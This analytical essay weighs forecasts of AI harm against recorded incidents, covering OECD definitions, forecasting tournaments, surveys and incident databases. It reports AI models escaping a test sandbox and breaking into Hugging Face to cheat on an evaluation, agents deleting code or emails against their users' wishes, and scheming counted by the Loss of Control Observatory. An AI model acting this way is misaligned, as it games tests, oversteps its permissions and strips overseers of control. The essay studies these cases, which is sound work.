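# Predicted AI risks and observed AI harm: how large the gap is, why it exists and whether it will close

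## What is being compared when predicted AI risk is set against observed harm?

Predicted AI risk is the harm that researchers, companies and governments expect AI to cause or help people cause. Observed AI harm is documented harm that has already happened. The best-known warnings concern mass disinformation, cyberattacks, biological attacks and the loss of human control over AI systems. The documented harm is mostly smaller and of other kinds, such as fraud, fake sexual images and wrongful arrests. Predictions and records of harm often measure different things, so a gap between them isn't necessarily a sign of exaggeration or luck.

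The evidence on AI and attacks on computer networks includes capability results, forecasts and recorded attacks. In 2025 an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal, placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. That result concerns capability, and it harmed nobody. Later that year Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, forecast that AI systems with a wide range of uses would "soon" contribute to more incidents and more severe ones, including harm to property and infrastructure. An actual attack was recorded in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems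 of another AI company, Hugging Face. They obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The attack fits Wei and Heim's forecast, but almost any outcome would have, because they gave no date, number of incidents or size of harm. They had little reason to, since their paper is about how to report incidents. The competition result doesn't show whether the forecast was right either, because a high placing doesn't imply any particular number of attacks.

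### Risk, hazard and incident

Wei and Heim noted in 2025 that no definition of an AI incident was generally accepted. The most useful one for this purpose comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, because it separates harm that happened from harm that could have happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out this definition.

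Risk refers to potential harm. Perset and Aranda treat it as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. In the simplest version, the two are multiplied. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing $1 billion then has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million every year. The certain loss appears in every annual record, but the rare one is absent in 999 years out of 1,000, on average, so a short record can show no losses even when the risk is large.

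An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a chain of events in which an AI system, through its development, its use or a malfunction, leads "directly or indirectly" to at least one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
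- harm to property, communities or the environment

The categories on the list are broad. Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Perset and Aranda place disinformation under breaches of fundamental rights.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. A near miss, in which harm could have followed but didn't, is therefore a hazard.

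A serious AI incident involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Much of this definition depends on the word "serious", which Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to define. They also accept that small incidents may add up to a serious one. Their most severe category is the AI disaster, a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The gravest warnings about AI concern disasters in this sense.

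### Four cases

**A deepfake fraud that succeeds.** A deepfake is synthetic video, imagery or sound that imitates a real person. Wei and Heim's list of recent harms includes a $25.6 million scam that AI helped to carry out. The fraud is an incident because the victim's financial loss is harm to property. Whether it is a serious incident depends on the jurisdiction's threshold. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a case in the same category, a woman caught in a scam involving a false Brad Pitt.

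Suppose an agent with access to a firm's servers starts to delete the firm's code, and an engineer cuts off its access before the firm loses anything. Under the OECD's definition, this near miss is a hazard. If the engineer had acted too late, the same behavior by the agent would have been an incident, like the real case Wei and Heim mention in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Wei and Heim would count both versions as incidents, because their working definition includes near misses. A database that followed their definition would therefore hold more entries than one that followed the OECD's, even if both drew on the same events.

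**A model that passes a dangerous-capability test** has shown that it can do something that would help an attacker, such as exploiting a software flaw. Passing the test harms nobody, so it isn't an incident. Whether it is a hazard depends on whether it could plausibly lead to harm. CSIS argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. On that view, a pass matters more if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and its maker can no longer control its use. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, noted in a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace. Keeping a model in the laboratory doesn't remove the hazard, however. The Hugging Face break-in began in a developer's own test,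 and Globaia's *Already Happening*, a curated record of AI harms, classes the break-in as an incident because the agents compromised real systems.

**A wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error.** In August 2024 a man tried to cash an apparently fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky. A detective used face-recognition software and identified him as Alain Vizcay Osorio, who was at work in Nebraska that day. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, police arrested Osorio in January 2025, he spent 15 days in custody before he got bail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in May. Osorio sued, and a federal judge has let the suit proceed because police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court has yet to test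 Osorio's allegations against evidence. If they are true, the arrest violated a fundamental right and is an incident.

Another man, Jalil Richardson, spent 86 days in custody after a mistaken match in Jacksonville, Florida, and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The harm was serious, but the sheriff's office disputes that face recognition was the deciding factor. Under the OECD's wording, "directly or indirectly", an event can be an AI incident even if AI caused only part of the harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lets people who report an incident choose how the AI system was linked to the event, with options that include direct cause, contributing factor, overreliance and human error.

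### Three meanings of "the gap"

People who speak of a gap between AI risk and AI harm may be comparing the harm that was predicted with the much smaller amount recorded in databases, court files and news reports. This is the everyday meaning.

A different comparison is between recorded harm and the harm that actually occurred, and the harm missing from the records is the undercount. Reason reports that the American Civil Liberties Union has identified at least 15 people whom US police have arrested since 2019 on the basis of bad face-recognition results. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* notes that an earlier version of this tally was a count of documented cases, not a national estimate. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) gives the same warning about its 499 publicly reported incidents. The databases it drew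 on define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to include harm that builds up over months or years.

Analysis of the records can also overstate harm. When a report didn't establish whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues coded the worst case. For example, one user had a dog put down after a chatbot argued for it. The researchers treated the decision as a mistake that caused significant harm, although it may have been the right one.

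Finally, one can compare tested capability with harm. CSIS pictures an attacker climbing a ladder to a gate, with the harmful outcome behind it. AI can add rungs, such as code, plans or troubleshooting, but the attacker may still lack materials, money or an audience. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that showing a system can complete a task is, by itself, weak evidence of when the system will attempt it, how reliably it will succeed or whether its deployment permits the harm. Tests may also underestimate what a system can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape detection.

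A little algebra shows how the harm comparisons fit together. Let F be the harm forecast for a period, A the harm that actually occurred in it and R the recorded part of A. Then:

F − R = (F − A) + (A − R)

The apparent gap between prediction and reality is F − R, forecast harm minus recorded harm. It is easy to compute, but the two terms that add up to it are not. F − A is the gap in the strict sense, the harm forecast for a period minus the harm that occurred in it. A − R is the undercount, the harm that occurred but was not recorded.

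Suppose a forecaster predicts that voice-cloning fraud will cost a country $1 billion a year for two years. In the second year, banks start calling customers back before large transfers, and the police introduce a simple online form for reporting fraud.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast loss (F) | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| Actual loss (A) | $400m | $300m |
| Recorded loss (R) | $100m | $200m |
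| Forecast minus recorded (F − R) | $900m | $800m |
| Forecast minus actual (F − A) | $600m | $700m |
| Undercount (A − R) | $300m | $100m |
| Test calls in which the best model deceives the listener | 20% | 60% |

Actual fraud fell by a quarter, moving further from the forecast. A journalist with access only to the records would write that fraud had doubled and was getting closer to the forecast. Over the same period, the best model's success rate in tests tripled, so capability rose while harm fell.

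### What a fair comparison needs

Predicted risks and observed harms can only be compared if they are of the same kind. A thousand deepfake frauds neither confirm nor refute a warning about engineered pathogens. Mismatches are easy to miss because risk reports and incident databases differ in scope. The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and leaves out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Privacy and copyright violations can still count as incidents under the OECD's definition, so a general incident database may include kinds of harm that the 2026 report leaves out.

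Predicted and observed harm must also be compared at the same severity threshold. A forecast of disasters should be judged by whether disasters occur, however many lesser incidents there are. It is also a mistake to dismiss a forecast of many moderate harms because no disaster has happened. Legal reporting rules set their own thresholds, which may differ from a forecaster's.

The comparison also depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without AI. Fraudsters stole money long before voice cloning. If a gang that stole $25 million with a deepfake would have stolen $20 million by ordinary email, AI added $5 million, although a database might list the full sum. A fair baseline also has to account for harm that AI may prevent. For instance, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July break-in within hours instead of days, according to CSIS.

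For misuse, researchers try to measure the difference from the baseline directly. They call it uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools that person had before. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Because this is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, if one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, the result would imply about one in three of the AI group. Writing a protocol is also only one step in recovering a virus, and uplift on one step may not carry over to the whole task. CSIS also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect of AI on completing the multistage work itself.

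Comparing harm between years also requires a measure of exposure, which is how much AI is used in settings where it could cause harm. This could be the number of users, agent runs or hours of operation. Eurasia Review reports that police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial of live face recognition and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The error rate was 0.0009% per face scanned and nearly 4% per alert. At the same rate per scan, ten times as many scans would produce about 80 wrong alerts without any change in the software.

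The last condition is that the forecast and the observed harm cover the same period, and the forecast is usually the cause when they don't. Perset and colleagues call an increase in AI incidents "inevitable" as AI spreads through economies, but they don't say how large it will be or when it will happen. Even when a forecast gives a date, nobody can show in 2026 that a forecast for 2030 is wrong. Other warnings are conditional forecasts, which apply only if something else happens first, such as a model reaching a given level of skill in biology, and nobody can score them until it does.

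## What harms were predicted, and how precisely?

People have predicted AI harms ranging from deepfakes and mass manipulation to engineered viruses and human extinction. To check a prediction, a reader needs to know what event it predicts, by when, and with what probability. Many public warnings leave out at least one of these.

### From dated probabilities to "could"

Predictions that give a probability and a date are the easiest to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 0.35% chance that by 2030 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute.

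After the tournament, the organisers also asked participants for forecasts that assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arise by 2070. AGI here means, roughly, AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour. Under that assumption, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave a median 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. Without it, their median for extinction caused by AI was 0.225%. Nobody will be able to score the 1% forecast if AGI hasn't arrived by 2070.

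Warnings that something "could" happen are much harder to check. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that AI "could do devastating cyber attacks" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026), but he named no target, amount of damage or date. *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (Brown, 2026) reported the view of people in the industry that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade". Even with that deadline, humanity surviving the decade wouldn't prove the claim false, because it is only about what AI "could" do. The safety researcher Paul Christiano went a little further, seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*,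 2026), but he too gave no number or date.

A long-run forecast can be precise but take too long to resolve to be a useful test of the forecaster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey that asked 655 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5%, which can't be fully scored until 2123. Political forecasts can also take decades to resolve. *Long range subjective probability* uses questions about national borders and nuclear powers that experts answered in 1988 and 1997, and the last of these couldn't be scored until 2022.

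### How to score a warning

The Brier score is a common measure of forecast accuracy. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster issues twenty warnings and gives each a 10% chance. If the probabilities are sound, about two of the events should happen, so eighteen non-events are no failure. Here is how she would compare with people who gave other probabilities for the same twenty events:

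| Probability given to each event | Average score if two happen | Average score if none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.81 |

With two events, the 10% forecaster only narrowly beats the person who dismissed every warning. When events are rare, it takes many forecasts to tell a good forecaster from someone who dismisses every warning.

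A complete absence of events would not prove her wrong either. If the twenty risks are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If they all depend on the same thing, such as whether one company loses control of one model, the chance of no events could be as high as 90%, in which case there would be a 10% chance of all twenty happening together.

A statement that a harm "could" happen can't be scored, because it gives no probability to put into the formula. It can't count as wrong if the harm never happens, so it shouldn't count as right if the harm does happen.

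### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reports the same median for the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents.

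For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. Different random groups saw different versions of the extinction question. One group estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Another group estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. The wording evidently changed the answers, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome, so it can't be more probable than all of them combined.

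Wording can matter far more than that. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing how the question was asked changed college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI by a factor of nearly a million. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but the difference between 5% and 10% is still not very meaningful.

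The fourth survey, from December 2024, was not published until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The median for the "future AI advances" question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling probably exaggerates the change, because many people answer in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next. The quartiles reported in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* imply that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Individual experts differ even more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who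 considers it effectively zero.

More of these researchers worry about false information than about extinction. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information such as deepfakes, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality. According to Portfolio, the 2024 figures were similar, and only 46% had that much concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

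These answers aren't forecasts, and no future event could show that 86% was too high. As Grace and colleagues point out, a respondent may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both.

### Experts against superforecasters

The 2022 tournament involved more work for participants than a survey does. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The table shows the median forecasts for AI risk that Hadshar reports. In the table, "experts" means only the AI specialists.

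| AI causes, by the end of | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of humans within five years: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Death of more than 10% of humans within five years: experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans left: experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

After months of argument, the groups still disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any workable way to kill so many people. Sceptics pointed to the logistics, the millions of people who live in remote places, and human defences. The worried side pointed to engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

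A later Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked yet, so the tournament used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest predictions earned the best scores. Participants who scored well tended to give lower risks. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3% among all AI experts and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth, though that fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage also came from predicting one another, which may show only that they are a small group who often talk.

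If no catastrophe on this scale happens by 2030, the forecasts of 0.01% and 0.35% will both get almost perfect Brier scores, so the result will be little evidence of which camp forecast better.

### A one-in-five chance of catastrophe by 2030?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for the same date. They come from a late 2025 Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasoning and can revise their answers. The study covered 24 risks, and each of the 272 participants rated severity only for those within their expertise. Assuming companies and governments carried on as usual, participants gave an average probability of a catastrophe by late 2030 of 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the centralisation of power and 12.8% for false information.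 The average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

Much of the difference from the tournament comes from how "catastrophe" was defined. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. An AI-enabled attack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but not in the tournament.

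The Delphi forecasts will also be hard to score. A catastrophe could consist of intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy, and observers may not agree on whether that has happened. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%, or 12% if governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of those measures brief, so in 2030 people may disagree about which number applies.

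Saeri and colleagues warn against combining their estimates for the eighteen risks, since they didn't ask about the combined probability and expect catastrophes to be correlated. If the risks were independent, eighteen at 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* wrongly described the result as a 10% chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, which turns separate estimates for eighteen risks into one estimate for AI as a whole.

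### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, these questions concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, climate technology and AI progress. None was about harm caused by AI, so the tournament's main AI risk forecasts remain untested.

Superforecasters and experts both clearly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, these forecasts get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%,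 and experts 24.6%.

The evidence doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these questions had no significant correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, has also publicly graded 69 of them as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Many of the misses had the right direction but came too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. It marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The grade was still correct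 because the prediction had a deadline, and people who warn about AI can't claim credit for being early unless they gave a date.

### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said while moderating a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit that "there's a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates". AI systems keep coming out without ending the world, he said, and people are starting to discount the predictions. He was describing how the public reacts, but an accusation of crying wolf usually implies that the advocates' predictions have already failed.

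In a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns looked for specific predictions of AI-caused catastrophe that had since proved false. None of the accusations that the writer examined cited one, and an open call on Twitter produced none that qualified. Several supposed examples did not meet this standard. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, over concerns about misinformation and similar misuse, not catastrophe. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction cannot be proved false before 2043. The 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" gave no date or probability.

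One mistake the review found was a 2023 proposal by The Future Society, a non-profit, for strict rules on a class of models that it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It set the threshold so low that some models already in use exceeded it. The review's writer counts this as bad policy advice rather than a failed prediction, which seems fair, though people who heard the advice understandably remember it as a false alarm.

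The most direct evidence against the review would be a failed, dated prediction of catastrophe from a prominent advocate. The search could have missed some, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the call for examples on Twitter and the writer's followers were disproportionately sympathetic. One example would disprove the claim that there are none, and a pattern of them would support the charge against the movement.

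A more serious problem is the review's standard for a failed prediction. Someone who spends years suggesting that disaster is close, without ever naming a year, would pass with a clean record. The review makes a good case that advocates have made few falsified predictions, but part of the reason is that so many of their warnings can't be falsified. To the writer's credit, the review does set a deadline: if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't emerged within ten years, or by about 2035, it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

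The American public does not appear to have stopped listening to the warnings. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), although one poll can't show whether belief is rising or falling. Roose may have been more accurate about the debate among commentators. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, describes the "doomers" as seeming to lose the argument for most of two years, until OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

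### Forecasters with something to gain

Warnings about AI can bring campaigners donations, sell books and make an AI company's product sound powerful, while reassurance can help the same company avoid regulation. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that insiders' fear of extinction is "not a marketing stunt" and accused executives of sounding calmer in public than in private, according to the International Business Times. Outsiders can't verify either claim because both depend on what people privately believe. These motives are a reason to ask any forecaster for a date, a threshold and a past record, though they don't make a forecast wrong.

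The choice of forecasters can also bias the results, even when everyone answers honestly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential. By contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a Harvard event on AI risk put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40–60% before the event began. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

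Forecasters' grades of their own predictions need the same scrutiny. The State of AI Report counted two of its ten predictions from 2025 as full hits, but giving half credit for five partial hits raises its score from 20% to 45%. The report advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion, and it gives a reason for every grade so that readers can check whether the grading was too generous.

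## What AI incidents have been recorded?

Checking a forecast of AI harm requires a record of what happened. Several organisations keep one, but their totals differ widely. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about AI mishaps, recorded 362 incidents for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, citing Stanford University's AI Index. The OECD's automated monitor counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The totals differ because the two organisations look for different things in different ways, not because that month was worse than all of 2025.

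### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database relies on news coverage and on people who submit it. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes how the database merges all reports about one event into a single entry. An entry does not establish that AI caused harm. The database includes near harms as well as harms, and most of its titles contain a word such as "allegedly" or "reportedly" because the underlying articles often describe lawsuits, arrests and complaints that no court has decided.

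Editors also search for incidents themselves, and their choice of what to search for affects the totals. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a review by one of the editors, covers 148 entries added between May and July 2026. Reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to read the local press more closely and then look for earlier incidents. As a result, 14 of the 25 new entries on political influence concern Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place. Without these entries, however, most of the events would have gone unnoticed outside Kosovo.

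The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database by cause, kind of harm and severity. Because the tracker and the database use the same reports, a rise in both would be only one piece of evidence.

The classification of incidents is also less certain than the charts suggest. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of the harm was only 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Several language models did at least as well when compared with the answers the reviewers later settled on together, but matching such a low score isn't much of an achievement. Ten incidents are also too few to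 draw firm conclusions about the other 1,600 or so. A chart of "severe" AI incidents over time therefore depends heavily on judgements about which two informed people may well disagree.

The OECD's monitor replaces the editors with software, which groups news articles about the same event, writes a summary and decides whether the event is an incident or a hazard. In mid-September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) held about 17,048 incidents and hazards. That total doesn't show how many of them involved harm. Of sixteen entries it displayed for the first half of that month, eight were incidents and eight were hazards. Among the hazards was a foiled school attack in Argentina, which was a genuine near miss. The others were:

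- a warning by the head of an Australian bank about job losses
- a warning by India's central bank
- an argument about whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin
- a call by experts for talks between the US and China
- two military programmes
- a study of AI agents in a simulated world

Perset and Aranda's definition of a hazard is broad enough to include some predictions of harm. If a bank executive repeats a prediction of AI harm and a newspaper covers it, the prediction can become an entry in the record of AI events. This makes it harder to check forecasts against the record.

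The software also sometimes merges separate events or splits one event into several entries. One entry combines the break-in at Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Two others, dated a day apart, appear to describe the same disclosure by Anthropic about misuse of its models. When a British project reported more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July, the monitor logged them all as one event, titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (OECD, 2026).

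### The Loss of Control Observatory

The British project is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It searches X, formerly Twitter, for posts with evidence that an AI system has misbehaved, and doesn't use news reports.

The centre's researchers are interested in "scheming", by which they mean an AI system covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what its users or developers intend. They also count behaviour that might lead to scheming, such as openly ignoring an instruction. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, describe how they filtered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026:

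1. A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception, shock or fear, and that contained an image or a link to a shared conversation.
2. A fast, cheap language model threw out posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming. It had instructions to keep anything borderline, and it kept 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read what was left, including the screenshots, and scored each post from 0 to 9. This time the instruction was to choose the lower score when in doubt. 895 posts scored 5 or more.
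4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and dropped those that described experiments, which left 698 incidents.

A score of 5 means that the post contains clear evidence of misbehaviour and that an ordinary error is the less plausible explanation. It also means that the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or there are doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have cut the total to 182. Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9.

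To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Their agreement was 0.70, on the same kind of scale as MIT's, and the model's agreement with their joint verdict was 0.77, so the model scores posts about as an expert would. But neither the model nor an expert can tell from a screenshot whether somebody doctored it or what the user had typed earlier to provoke the behaviour. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors accept that some reports may be false. They compare their data to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines, and a sudden cluster of reports is worth investigating even though nobody verifies every one.

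Most of the incidents are small. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an Australian gym member whose AI agent, without his knowledge, removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular morning class to give him the place. Most people who posted incidents in 2026 were software developers describing problems at work. The Observatory says that most cases caused no significant harm but that a growing share are of higher severity. By severity it means how deceptive or misaligned the behaviour was, not how much damage it did.

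Under the OECD's definition, many of the Observatory's incidents would count as hazards at most. The Observatory may also leave out some very serious events, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because its method excludes experiments and the break-in began in a developer's own test.

### The counts

| Record | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2023 | 149 |
| AI Incident Database | 2024 | 233 |
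| AI Incident Database | 2025 | 362 (346 in another count) |
| OECD monitor | Peak month, early 2026 | 435 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | June 2026 | 158 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | July 2026 | 306 |
| Loss of Control Observatory | 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 |

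The yearly figures for 2023 to 2025 come from the AI Index, as reported in *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026). The Observatory's figures for June onwards come from IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Observatory's August report.

Adding these rows together could double-count events that appear in more than one record. For example, the Observatory lists an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. This is apparently the same case that the AI Incident Database entered as an agent's attempt to delete a Meta executive's emails.

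### Why two counts of the same year differ

The figure of 346 incidents for 2025 comes from an analysis by Cybernews, a security news site, reported in Voice&Data (2026). Stanford's figure of 362 comes from the same database. The two teams may have applied slightly different rules, but the figures most likely differ because the teams counted at different times, and incidents from past years are still being added to the database.

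Of the 148 entries added between May and July 2026, only 56 are dated in those three months. Another 35 are from earlier in 2026, 41 are from 2025, 12 are older and four have no date. If editors add 41 incidents from 2025 every three months, two counts of that year's incidents made about five weeks apart would differ by 16. Some incidents are added much later. An entry added in September 2026 describes a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to follow his estranged wife and was arrested in October 2022.

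The 2025 total is therefore still growing. If Stanford counted incidents by the date they happened and finished before May, the 41 late entries alone would raise its figure above 400.

The lag also affects comparisons between years, because incidents from the most recent year have had the least time to be recorded. The fairest comparison uses counts taken equally soon after each year ended. Stanford's AI Index roughly allows this. Its 2025 edition reported 233 recorded incidents for 2024, and its 2026 edition reported 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

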